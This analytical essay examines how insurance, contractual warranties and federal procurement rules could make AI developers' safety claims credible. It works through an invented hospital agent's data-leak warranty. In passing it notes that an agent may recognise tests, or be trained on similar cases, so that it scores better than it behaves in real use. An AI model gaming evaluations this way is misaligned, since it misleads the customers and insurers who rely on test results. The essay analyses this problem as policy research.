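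Retentions expose the parties to some loss, though less than they used to. They were once about 2% of the price, often split equally, which would have cost each side up to $1 million in this sale. Where the seller gives no indemnity, the buyer bears all of today's $500,000 retention, which encourages the buyer to check but does not make the seller more careful.

The seller also remains liable for fraud, which is a good deterrent to lying but a much weaker one to carelessness. A founder who never asks the engineers where the training data came from has probably not committed fraud, and has little reason to ask when an insurer is paying.

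Lockton has the most direct evidence. Among policies it placed in 2024, buyers had made claims on 7% of those without a seller indemnity and 6% of those with a limited one. For 2025 policies, the figure was 3% for both groups. Lockton says the difference was also small in earlier years.

These figures suggest that removing the seller's last small stake makes little difference. They don't show what happens when the stake falls from 10% to almost nothing, because the sellers in the comparison group had already given up most of their liability. Buyers also have years left to claim on the recent policies.

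Careless buyers may not be the main cause of claims. HWF Partners, a specialist broker, studied 18,563 policies from outside North America and concluded that most claims came from risks that no investigation could have found, according to Claims Magazine's *HWF Partners research points to record-breaking year for W&I in EMEA* (2026). However, a broker is not a neutral judge of its clients' care.

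Griffith predicted that the insurance might not survive a downturn in deals or in the insurance market. It survived the fall in deals after 2021. A downturn in the insurance market is a harder test, and that market has only recently begun to tighten. Lockton reports that three insurers have left and that premiums are rising.

### The claims record

Respondents to Griffith's 2018 survey said that claims were rarely large and that most settled within the retention, but that no longer describes the market well.

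Euclid Transactional (2026), which underwrites policies and handles claims on behalf of insurers, published a study of nine years of claims in January 2026. The insurers it acts for had paid more than $1 billion in total. Recamara reports in *Euclid Transactional flags rising RWI claims severity in latest report* that they made 44 payments in the year to June 2025, totaling more than $314 million, or about $7.1 million each. Payments of $20 million or more made up over 45% of the money.

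Marsh's 2026 report shows a similar pattern. Claims Journal reports that in North America, Marsh's clients made 289 new claims in 2025, 9% fewer than the year before, but received more than $412 million, 39% more. Worldwide, Marsh counted 665 claims and nearly $650 million in payments.

Both firms have an interest in reporting large payouts. Marsh earns money by placing policies, and large payouts reassure buyers that insurers pay claims. Euclid considers current premiums well below a sustainable level and can use the payouts to argue for higher ones. A payment on a policy that Euclid underwrote and Marsh placed could also appear in both firms' totals.

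A rough calculation suggests that Euclid may be right about prices. The broker Aon's *2026 Global Transaction Solutions Claims Study Highlights* (2026) reports that about 18% of the North American policies Aon placed between 2019 and 2023 have had at least one claim. Lockton's clients received a payment above the retention in about 36% of their resolved claims. These figures imply a payment on about 6.5% of policies. Spinelli's firm, the broker WTW, reports an average payment of about half the limit, or $5 million in the example. The insurer would then expect to pay about $325,000 on a policy that earned it $300,000, before paying staff and brokers.

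This estimate combines figures from three firms' clients and may be too high. In Lockton's data, only 7% to 19% of paid claims reached half the limit, depending on deal size. If the average payment were a quarter of the limit, the expected cost would be about $160,000.

**Which warranties fail.** Claims about financial statements are the most common in Marsh's North American data (26%), followed by legal compliance and taxes. Together, the three make up 56% of claims. Tax claims are usually small. Claims over false financial statements are far larger, because the buyer often based its price on a multiple of the reported earnings. These claims account for more than half of the money Marsh's clients received worldwide, and for 38% of Aon's North American payments on policies placed since 2019. Important contracts come next in Aon's figures, at 21%, and intellectual property accounts for 11%.

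**How long claims take.** Half of Lockton's claims arrive within a year of the policy's start and more than 80% within two years. Insurers resolve and pay 52% within a year of receiving notice and 77% within 18 months. In Marsh's North American data for 2025, most of the money went, for the first time, to claims that buyers reported more than a year after closing. By then a typical seller's indemnity would have expired.

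Lockton also reports that insurers denied only 2% of its clients' claims, but about 64% of resolved claims brought no payment above the retention. Many were probably too small to exceed it, and buyers may have dropped others. Aon's survey of insurers found that only about 1% of claims go to arbitration or court, so very few disputes become public.

### How underwriters treat AI companies

Foley Hoag's *M&AI* reports that underwriters have started checking for themselves how a company uses AI, and that exclusions are beginning to appear. The law firm expects more exclusions. Underwriters usually rely on the buyer's investigation, so their own checks may mean that they don't yet trust buyers to know what to look for.

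According to Lockton, some insurers broadly exclude copyright infringement, particularly if the company trains an important model of its own on publicly available data. Lockton nevertheless sees signs that insurers are becoming more willing to cover AI deals.

Suppose the buyer in the $100 million sale settles the publisher's complaint about training data for $2 million. An ordinary policy would pay $1.5 million of that in the first year, but a policy with the copyright exclusion would pay nothing. The buyer would then need an indemnity from the seller for this risk, probably backed by an escrow, so the seller could not leave the sale with the whole price.

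Insurers may also be wary of AI companies for a reason that predates the current boom. One underwriter told Griffith that deals for a company's technology were especially risky, because a buyer who wants one asset may not examine the rest of the business closely. Many purchases of AI start-ups are probably deals of this kind.

Warranties about how a model behaves would cause different problems. Foley Hoag suggests that sellers could warrant their ability to maintain and update AI systems after closing, which comes close to a forward-looking statement. If a seller promised that a model never gives inaccurate answers, the insurer would not have to pay, because the buyer's team would know the promise was false. A warranty that the model made no more than 12 errors in a specified test is much easier to insure, because it describes a past event and the underwriter can ask for the logs.

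### Why insurers can cover these warranties

Insurers can price warranties in company sales partly because they see many similar deals. Marsh alone placed more than 3,800 policies on nearly 1,800 transactions in 2025 (Recamara, *Transactional risk insurance hits new highs amid rising M&A complexity*), though that total includes tax and other cover. Most companies have accounts, tax returns and contracts, and sellers give broadly similar warranties about them. An insurer that can't tell whether a particular seller's accounts are accurate can still learn how often such warranties fail and what the failures cost.

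The underwriter can also read the buyer's investigation. The buyer has hired its own lawyers and accountants because it is about to spend $100 million, and it would want most of their work even without insurance. A hospital group that pays $4 million a year for an AI agent won't commission an investigation on that scale, so an underwriter would need a report from another independent source, such as an outside firm that tests models.

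The warranties in a company sale mostly concern facts that are already fixed when the seller gives them. Nothing the buyer does after closing can change last year's accounts, so insurance can't make the buyer careless about them. The leak rate of the hospital's agent, by contrast, depends on future updates and attackers and on the hospital's own access controls. A warranty about the result of a completed trial, or one that a filter was running on the day of signing, is much closer to what these insurers cover.

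Finally, each policy caps the insurer's loss, and one company's false accounts rarely mean that another's are false too. A cap would also limit the loss on each hospital's contract, but a single fault in a model could produce claims from every hospital that uses it.

The price would not carry over either. At 3% of the limit, $4 million of cover for the leak warranty would cost $120,000. Even before expenses, an insurer would lose money on average at that price if the chance of paying the full $4 million was above 3%. The developer in the earlier example put the chance that its agent leaked in 1 session in 2,000 at 20%. An insurer that agreed with that estimate would have to charge at least $800,000, a fifth of what the hospital group pays for the agent.

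## Insurance behind promises about AI performance

A few insurers already back promises about how well an AI system works. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, issued its first policy of this kind in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. Its product, aiSure, is the closest existing match to the hospital group's warranty, because it pays when an AI system performs worse than its seller guaranteed.

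### How aiSure works

The seller guarantees its customer a level of performance. Munich Re then examines how the seller built the model and looks for likely causes of trouble, such as unrepresentative training data, poor monitoring, or real-world data that drifts from the training data. It uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to miss that level. If the model does miss it, the insurance pays the compensation the seller promised.

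Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a seller who guarantees that a model will catch every fraudulent transaction. Each miss triggers a payment equal to the loss. No model catches everything, so the guarantee works like the indemnity for every leak in the hospital example. Munich Re also describes a car maker that insures its own AI quality checks against an error rate that rises above an agreed threshold, which is closer to the hospital group's warranty.

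Some invented figures show how the threshold and the variation in performance affect the cost. A seller guarantees that its model will catch at least 95% of a bank's fraudulent transactions each year, and promises $1 million for each percentage point below that. In an average year the model catches 96.5%. If yearly results follow a bell curve, the insurer can expect to pay:

| Standard deviation of yearly results | Guaranteed catch rate | Chance of falling short | Expected payment per year |
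|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 95% | 7% | $29,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 95% | 23% | $262,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 94% | 0.6% | $2,000 |

The less stable model is just as good on average, but costs nine times as much to insure. Munich Re bases its premium on both a model's quality and the stability of its performance. The last row shows that a seller can get a cheap policy by promising less, so a customer who doesn't know the threshold can't infer much from a low premium.

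*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages, after evaluating the tool. Screening mortgages and detecting fraud are narrow jobs that a model repeats many times, and its mistakes often become clear later, when a borrower defaults or a customer complains. A hospital agent does many different jobs, and some of its leaks may never be discovered.

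Munich Re also suggests that customers can skip long trials if an insurer covers the outcome. It is using Gilson's argument that a warranty can replace checking to sell insurance. Skipping the trial is reasonable for a bank that would recover all its fraud losses. A hospital should be more cautious, because a payment for each leak does not restore a patient's privacy.

### Mosaic, Armilla and AIUC

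In February 2026, the specialist insurer Mosaic began selling cover based on aiSure. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports an initial limit of 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. That would pay three hospital groups their $4 million each, but not a fourth in full. Mosaic's cyber specialists decide which risks to accept, and Munich Re supplies technical expertise and analysis. Claims should settle quickly because they depend on measured performance rather than a long investigation into fault.

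Mosaic leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to a company's existing insurance. Its head of AI underwriting said the new policy concerns "whether the AI's outputs are actually accurate". A misdirected patient record is both an inaccurate output and a data breach, so a developer that wanted to insure the hospital warranty would need the policy to include leaks explicitly. Munich Re does list data leaks among the losses that AI errors can cause.

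Armilla is an agency that sells AI insurance on behalf of insurers such as Chaucer and Axis Capital. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two of its products. One is a liability policy, launched in April 2025, whose limit rose to $25 million in January 2026. The other is a product warranty, which AI vendors use to stand out when selling to large companies. Both cover hallucinations, in which a model makes something up. The warranty is more relevant to the hospital group because it backs the product itself.

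The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the standard has 50 requirements and is partly modeled on SOC 2, a common audit of how companies protect data. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained the first policy based on the standard, which covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leakage. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* adds that the policy covers agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers.

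ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. If the testers divided them evenly, each category had about 417 tests. Even if the agents had passed every one, the 3/n rule would support only a claim that they fail less than about once in 140 tests of each kind. The tests simulate attacks and known failures, so agents may fail much less often in ordinary use. But the results couldn't confirm a leak rate of 1 in 10,000.

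A certificate also becomes less informative when the agent changes. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) advise insurers to encourage or require regular testing, and to work with model providers to monitor whether customers keep their safeguards running. Trout works at AIUC, which would benefit if insurers took this advice. AIUC has a further conflict of interest because it both writes the standard and arranges the insurance, although the insurers that would pay the claims have good reason to check its work.

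| Product | What has to happen | Where the money goes | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure through Mosaic | Measured performance falls below a defined standard | To the vendor, which can compensate its customer | 15 million (euros, US or Canadian dollars) |
| Armilla's liability policy | The insured company is liable for an AI error | To whoever the company owes | $25 million |
| AIUC's liability policy | The insured company is liable for an agent's failure | To whoever the company owes | $50 million |

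The liability policies have higher limits, but they may be worth less to a customer. Liability insurance generally pays what the insured company legally owes. A developer that supplies its service "as is", without a warranty, may owe the hospital group nothing for 1,000 leaks, and then a $50 million policy would pay nothing either.

### Whether insurers cover frontier developers' safety claims

Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI risks, relying mainly on insurers' public descriptions. They describe none of the 26 as covering the safety claims of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer may have negotiated such a policy privately, but this is unlikely. aiSure, for example, backs a guarantee that the seller has given its customers, and Anthropic's standard terms guarantee nothing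 about how its models behave.

OpenAI and Anthropic buy liability insurance. CSIS cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. In October 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that insurers may lack the expertise and the capacity to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

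False public statements are particularly hard to insure. Leung and colleagues found no product that clearly covers "AI-washing", in which a company misrepresents its AI. They don't consider this new, because liability policies have long excluded deliberate falsehoods. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is much broader. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, summarises it as covering every aspect of AI, including a company's external statements about AI. If that summary is right, the exclusion could apply even to an honest mistake in a system card.

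### What insuring the hospital warranty would cost

An insurer covering the hospital warranty would first estimate the chance of a breach. If it estimated a 5% chance each year of having to pay $4 million, its expected claims would be $200,000 a year. Its premiums also have to cover staff, brokers, the cost of holding capital, and profit. If 60% of premiums go to claims, it would have to charge $200,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $333,000 a year.

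| Chance that the developer owes $4 million | Expected payment | Premium | Share of the $4 million fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40,000 | $67,000 | 2% |
| 5% | $200,000 | $333,000 | 8% |
| 20% | $800,000 | $1.33 million | 33% |

The developer can charge the hospital group an extra $1.5 million for promising the rate. If the insurer put the chance of a breach above 22.5%, the premium would exceed that $1.5 million, and a developer that needed insurance would do better to promise a worse rate at a lower price.

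These premiums leave out the small payments that an honest developer owes through bad luck. A retention of $250,000 would spare the insurer nearly all of them, because the developer would pay for the first 50 leaks above the limit. The retention would also reduce the insurer's largest payment to $3.75 million and the premium at a 5% chance to about $313,000.

A large developer may decide not to insure. At a 20% chance of breach, the premium is $533,000 more than the expected payment, and a company with billions in revenue can bear a $4 million loss itself. A start-up is more likely to need the policy, since its promise may be worthless without it. The hospital group therefore shouldn't treat a lack of insurance as a sign that an agent is unsafe.

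### What a premium would reveal

Suppose two developers promise the same leak rate in the same words, and one insurer quotes a premium of $333,000 for the first and $1.33 million for the second. The hospital group can infer that the insurer considers the second developer four times as likely to owe the money. The group benefits from the insurer's examination of both agents without seeing either developer's test logs.

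A single quote is harder to interpret because the implied chance of breach depends on the share of the premium the insurer expects to spend on claims, which insurers rarely disclose for a single policy. A premium of $500,000 implies a 7.5% chance of breach if that share is 60%, but only 5% if it is 40%. The group would learn more by asking every bidder for a quote from the same insurer on identical wording. A developer with a high quote would prefer not to show it, but the group could treat a missing quote as a bad sign, as Grossman's buyers do with an unlabelled box.

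Evidence that the agent is safe would also lower the premium. Suppose the insurer starts with a 20% estimate and then runs a trial large enough to distinguish a leak rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 10,000. Nearly every agent that is as good as promised passes. The insurer thinks one in four leaky agents would pass too, because they recognise the test or because hospital work differs from it. After a pass, the chance that the agent is leaky falls to 5.9% (0.05 ÷ 0.85), and the premium falls from $1.33 million to about $392,000. If half of all leaky agents could pass, the premium would fall only to about $741,000. Better disguised, more realistic testing would therefore save an honest developer roughly $350,000 on this contract.

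Real use would provide even better evidence, so the insurer could cover one quarter at a time. If it saw a 20% chance of owing $1 million for the first quarter, it would charge a $333,000 premium. If the agent leaked only 50 times, the insurer might then put the chance of a breach at 2% for each remaining quarter, mostly because of updates, and the whole year would cost about $433,000. If the agent leaked 250 times instead, the insurer would presumably refuse to renew, so the hospital group would need the right to leave as well.

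However, insurance can make lying profitable. A developer that knows its agent leaks in 1 session in 2,000, but persuades the insurer that the chance of a breach is 5%, pays $333,000 and keeps almost $1.2 million of the extra $1.5 million. The insurer bears the $4 million loss. A retention of more than $1.5 million would remove the gain if the group were certain to prove the breach.

The insurer could also refuse to pay if the developer had hidden bad test results. That would deter the developer from hiding them, but it might leave the hospital group with nothing if the developer was short of money. The hospital group should therefore ask to be the policyholder, as buyers in company sales usually are, so that it could still recover its losses if the developer had lied.

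### Why the premium may be wrong

All this assumes that the insurer can estimate the chance of a breach, but it has little loss history to work from. The best early figures come from a September 2026 report by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND. Hinton reports that they examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Misinformation and deepfakes accounted for 599 of the incidents (84%), and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

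Neither figure is much help in estimating the hospital group's risk. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) points out that companies that use AI in their own work barely appear in the data. The databases cover only public incidents, so they miss unreported leaks. They also don't count uses, so an insurer that knew of 20 leaks would still need to know whether they came from 20,000 sessions or 20 billion.

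Insurers' own records also capture AI losses poorly. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it isn't in the top 20 in insurance claims data. Allianz, a large insurer, explains that AI losses are often recorded under other categories, such as cyber or product liability, and that most insurers can't yet track them. It believes the confirmed losses are only a small part of the total. That is plausible, though Allianz can't know how large the hidden part is.

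The known losses also vary enormously in size. CSIS compares the C$812 Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false statement with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover that settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. A warranty like the hospital group's avoids most of this uncertainty because it fixes the payment at $5,000 per leak, so the insurer has to estimate only how often the agent leaks.

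Pricing these warranties is still difficult. Suppose an insurer covers 100 similar warranties for a year and pays on five of them. Its best estimate of the chance of a breach is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the right premium could be anywhere from about $110,000 to $750,000. By the time the insurer has these results, developers will have replaced most of the models. Trout and colleagues conclude that conventional insurance statistics will always lag behind AI, and recommend using test scores to set prices instead.

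The problem of recognition also applies to test scores. A developer that knows what a standard tests for can also train its agent on similar cases, which will improve the agent's score more than its behaviour in a hospital. An insurer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and changing them often, but this makes it harder for customers to judge whether the tests are good.

An insurer that can't tell good agents from bad ones may attract mainly the bad ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose half of all developers have a 1% chance of breach and the other half have a 20% chance. An insurer that charged everyone the same price would need about $700,000 from each. The safer developers expect to owe only $40,000 each, so most would decline, and the insurer would have to raise its price to $1.33 million. That price would be accurate for the developers that remained,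 but customers would learn nothing about the developers that declined.

Competition may push premiums down without making anyone safer. An insurer that wants to gain share early in a new market might charge $333,000 for a risk it estimates at 10%, and accept an expected loss of $67,000 before expenses. A customer who assumed normal pricing would estimate the risk at only 5%. Leung and colleagues observe that agencies such as Armilla and AIUC dominate the market for AI policies. Agencies that earn commission on each sale have less to lose from a low price than the insurers that pay the claims.

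Many agents depend on the same few models. Trout and colleagues estimate that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one model could cause losses for many customers at once, so an insurer may add a similar charge to every policy on agents that use it. This charge reflects the insurer's total exposure, so it does not indicate how careful any one developer is.

The insurer may also exclude such faults, as Trout and colleagues suggest it should for now. Suppose a start-up builds the hospital agent on another company's model, and a fault in that model causes 800 of the 1,000 leaks. With the exclusion, only the other 200 leaks count, which is within the promised number, so the insurer owes nothing. The start-up's low premium would be accurate only for the part of the agent that the start-up wrote.

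### General insurers' exclusions

Specialist insurers are adding cover for AI, while general insurers are preparing to remove it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurers. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the broadest, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury linked to generative AI from general liability policies. Personal and advertising injury traditionally includes some invasions of privacy.

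State regulators have mostly allowed insurers to add AI exclusions. By April 2026 they had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, according to a report in *The Information* cited by CSIS. CSIS also says that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO wording, didn't know in July how many insurers were adopting it, and RAND had no figures in September. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expects rapid adoption but that some insurers may cover the risk for an extra premium.

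According to Hinton's account of the RAND report, the largest group of insurers sells policies that neither include nor exclude AI, so customers may have cover but can expect a dispute. The hospital group could easily face one. CSIS notes that separate cyber policies still cover privacy breaches involving AI, but Leung and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system. The hospital group gave the agent its access, so an insurer could argue that the access was authorized.

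CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight common kinds of business insurance. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available. These counts make the gap look larger than it is, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover each risk, and an employment policy isn't meant to cover a patent dispute. Leung and colleagues, who included specialist products, found that insurers claimed to offer cover in 53% of the combinations where they took any position. But that figure relies on marketing material, and the researchers expect that reading the actual policies would lower it substantially.

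CSIS argues that insurers are withdrawing mainly because they can't see which models their customers run, how they use them or whether their safeguards exist. It recommends licensing independent organisations to verify these things and creating a national database of AI incidents. Both measures would help an insurer price the hospital warranty, and the verifiers could also count the leaks.

CSIS also fears that companies will treat uninsurable uses of AI as though the law had banned them. That seems too strong, since customers already accept contracts that leave them with nearly all the risk. Customers are more likely to push harder for warranties. A hospital group whose own insurer excludes AI has to bear the loss itself or get the developer to bear it.

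Insuring the developer's warranty may also be more efficient than insuring each customer. If 500 hospitals use the same agent and each is insured separately, their insurers would have to examine it up to 500 times, with less access to the test logs than the developer could give a single insurer. If a single insurer examined the agent to cover the developer's warranty, each hospital's own insurer would need to check only how that hospital had set it up.

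## Who can demand a safety warranty and who can sue on it

In the invented hospital example, only the hospital group can claim under the leak warranty. The patients whose records leaked did not sign the contract, and the $5,000 per leak covers only the group's costs. Other people whom a model could harm have even less connection to a contract, because neither they nor their hospital bought anything from the developer.

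A safety warranty therefore protects the public only if someone with bargaining power demands it and wants roughly what the public wants. Some statutes penalise false safety claims made outside a contract, but most of them would do little about a misstated leak rate.

### Patients and other outsiders

An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract as a "third-party beneficiary". American courts generally allow this if the parties meant to benefit that person, but not if the person merely happened to gain.

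The California Supreme Court applied a strict version of this test in Goonewardene v. ADP (2019). An employee sued her employer's payroll company, claiming that its mistakes had left her underpaid. The court held that benefiting the outsider must be a motivating purpose of the contract, and that the employer had hired the payroll company to benefit itself. A hospital group that buys an agent to save staff time seems to have a similar purpose, so its patients would probably lose too.

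English law lets someone who is not a party to a contract enforce a term that benefits them, unless the parties intended otherwise. Commercial contracts routinely include a clause excluding this right.

The hospital group could ask for a clause that names its patients. Suppose the developer promises $500 to each patient whose data it leaks above the agreed rate, and each leak affects one patient. If the rate allows 200 leaks in a year and 1,000 occur, 800 patients would receive $400,000 in total, but the first 200 would get nothing for the same loss. A threshold makes sense for a hospital that can budget for some leaks, but it doesn't for individual patients. Paying all 1,000 patients would cost the developer $500,000. It would also owe $100,000 in a year with only the 200 allowed leaks, even though its claim was true.

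The parties to a contract have no similar reason to name complete strangers as beneficiaries. If a model helped an attacker shut down a water company, the company's customers would have to sue for negligence or under a statute. They could use the developer's system card as evidence of what the developer knew, but not as a promise to them.

### Who has the bargaining power

A hospital group that pays $4 million a year has little influence over a developer with billions in revenue. Hospitals could negotiate together, as many American ones already do when they buy drugs and equipment. Fifty such groups would together pay $200 million a year.

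Even powerful customers mostly want protection from their own losses. The hospital group would ask for a warranty about leaks, but has little reason to pay for one about weapons. It might prefer weaker safeguards. When Anthropic cut its biology blocks in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, a hospital laboratory would have welcomed the change if its harmless questions had been blocked. The laboratory would suffer almost none of the harm if the change helped somebody else make a weapon.

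Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell other developers' models. They have far more bargaining power than a hospital because developers also rely on them for computing and sometimes investment. But a reseller earns money from each sale and usually disclaims responsibility for the model's behaviour, so it has little reason to demand a warranty unless its own customers hold it responsible.

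Investors have the most influence just before they hand over their money, and some already ask for warranties about AI. However, they own part of the company that would pay them for a breach. If an investor with a 20% stake receives $10 million from the company, the payment reduces the value of the investor's shares by about $2 million. Investors may also accept risks that the public would reject, because they can lose no more than they invested but could gain much more.

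An insurer can demand tests before it covers a start-up, but a large developer can go without insurance. The insurer's financial interest in safety also stops at the policy limit. If the limit is $4 million, the insurer pays the same whether leaks cause $4 million or $40 million in losses.

Governments are supposed to represent the public, and they buy a lot of software. But they also use AI for their own purposes, including military ones, and may see a developer's safeguards as an obstacle.

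### Federal purchasing in the United States

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires federal agencies that want to buy a language model to ask the seller for its usage policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions to contracting officers in May.

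OMB wants these documents mainly to check whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. It doesn't tell agencies to get a promise that the rest of the card is accurate. Hickok (2026) also criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA) went further with a standard clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. It overrides any of the seller's terms that conflict with it. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, so a formal rulemaking still has to follow.

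Some of its provisions would help the hospital group. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the seller must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less truthful. OpenAI's standard terms require notice only of updates that materially reduce the service's functionality. The federal clause would probably have required notice of a change like Anthropic's cut to its biology blocks.

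The government may also run its own automated tests of a model's safety and suspend the model at any time. Under GSA's March draft, the government also did not have to reveal its test methods, so a developer could not easily train its model to pass.

The clause requires the seller to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model respond factually, but it does not guarantee a maximum failure rate. The March draft likewise required "reasonable" safeguards against unauthorised disclosure of data.

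The financial remedy is also limited. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the seller is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the affected order. That would be $1 million on an order the size of the hospital group's, and it would pay for the removal but not for any leaks. The cap would be 25 cents on an order at the price OpenAI offered each federal agency in August 2025, which was $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise.

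The history of the clause shows that sellers have bargaining power even against the federal government. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes the March draft, which put no cap on removal costs, as take-it-or-leave-it because existing suppliers would have 60 days to accept it or lose their place on GSA's main purchasing schedule. GSA published a second draft in June and received more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft's treatment of open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles". GSA softened both in the final version.

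**Resellers.** Federal agencies often buy models through intermediaries, and OMB acknowledges that the information agencies receive in these cases depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. GSA's clause makes the main contractor responsible for compliance and requires it to pass many of the terms on to subcontractors that handle government data. A reseller bound by these terms has a reason to demand matching promises from the developer. A hospital that buys through a cloud company could ask for the same arrangement.

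**Conflicts with the public interest.** A government customer may want a developer to remove a safeguard. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA's March draft clause followed the government's public break with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The draft gave the government a licence for any lawful purpose. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also barred a model from refusing a request because of the seller's "discretionary policies".

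Baker Botts slightly overstates this by reading it as a ban on sellers' safety restrictions. The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model, so a refusal learned in training might have remained in place. But a developer that kept a filter over the government's objection could have breached the contract, which is close to the opposite of a safety warranty.

The federal appeals court in Washington later upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If so, outsiders will find it harder to learn which safeguards a government customer has asked a developer to drop.

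The public normally cannot enforce a federal contract either. In Astra USA v. Santa Clara County (2011), a county that ran health clinics claimed that drug companies had overcharged it in breach of their pricing agreements with the federal government. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, even though the agreements existed to give such clinics lower prices. A patient harmed by a federal hospital's AI agent probably could not sue under GSA's clause either.

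### Triple damages for lying to the government

The False Claims Act gives federal buyers a much stronger remedy against dishonest sellers. A company that knowingly uses a false statement to obtain government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Inflation adjustments have raised that penalty to between about $14,000 and $29,000. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake.

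A recent cybersecurity case involved something close to a false system card. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information must score their own compliance with a federal security standard. LOGZONE gave itself the maximum score of 110, but government assessors later put it at minus 170, according to Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement* (2026). Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) reports that the company agreed in June to pay $507,144 to resolve the allegations. The National Law Review notes that this kind of self-assessment depends almost entirely on the honesty of the people who complete it.

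Suppose the hospital group were a federal agency, and the developer certified a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 knowing that the true rate was 1 in 2,000. If a court put the government's loss at $4 million, the developer would owe $12 million, plus up to about $340,000 in penalties on twelve monthly invoices. It gained $1.5 million from the lie, so it would lose money on average if the chance of having to pay was above about 12%, compared with 37.5% under the ordinary warranty.

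Triple damages could also solve the problem Dye identified, in which modest penalties lead sellers to hide more bad results. They would make hiding a result unprofitable if the chance of discovery were more than one in three, provided the developer had also certified that it had listed all its tests.

The Act also rewards people inside the company who reveal a lie. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, which on $12 million would be $1.8 million to $3.6 million. An engineer who has seen the test logs may be able to prove a lie that a customer never could. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports 1,297 new whistleblower suits that year, up from 980 the year before.

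Little of that money came from technology cases. According to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), cybersecurity settlements brought in just over $52 million, less than 1% of the total but triple the previous year's amount. AI cases may become more common as the government buys more AI. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) reports that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

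The false statement must also be "material", meaning roughly that it could have influenced the decision to pay. OMB tells agencies to label their AI requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which Baker Botts warns could trigger liability under the Act. But in Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), the Supreme Court held that such a label is relevant but not decisive. If an agency keeps paying after learning that the statement was false, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

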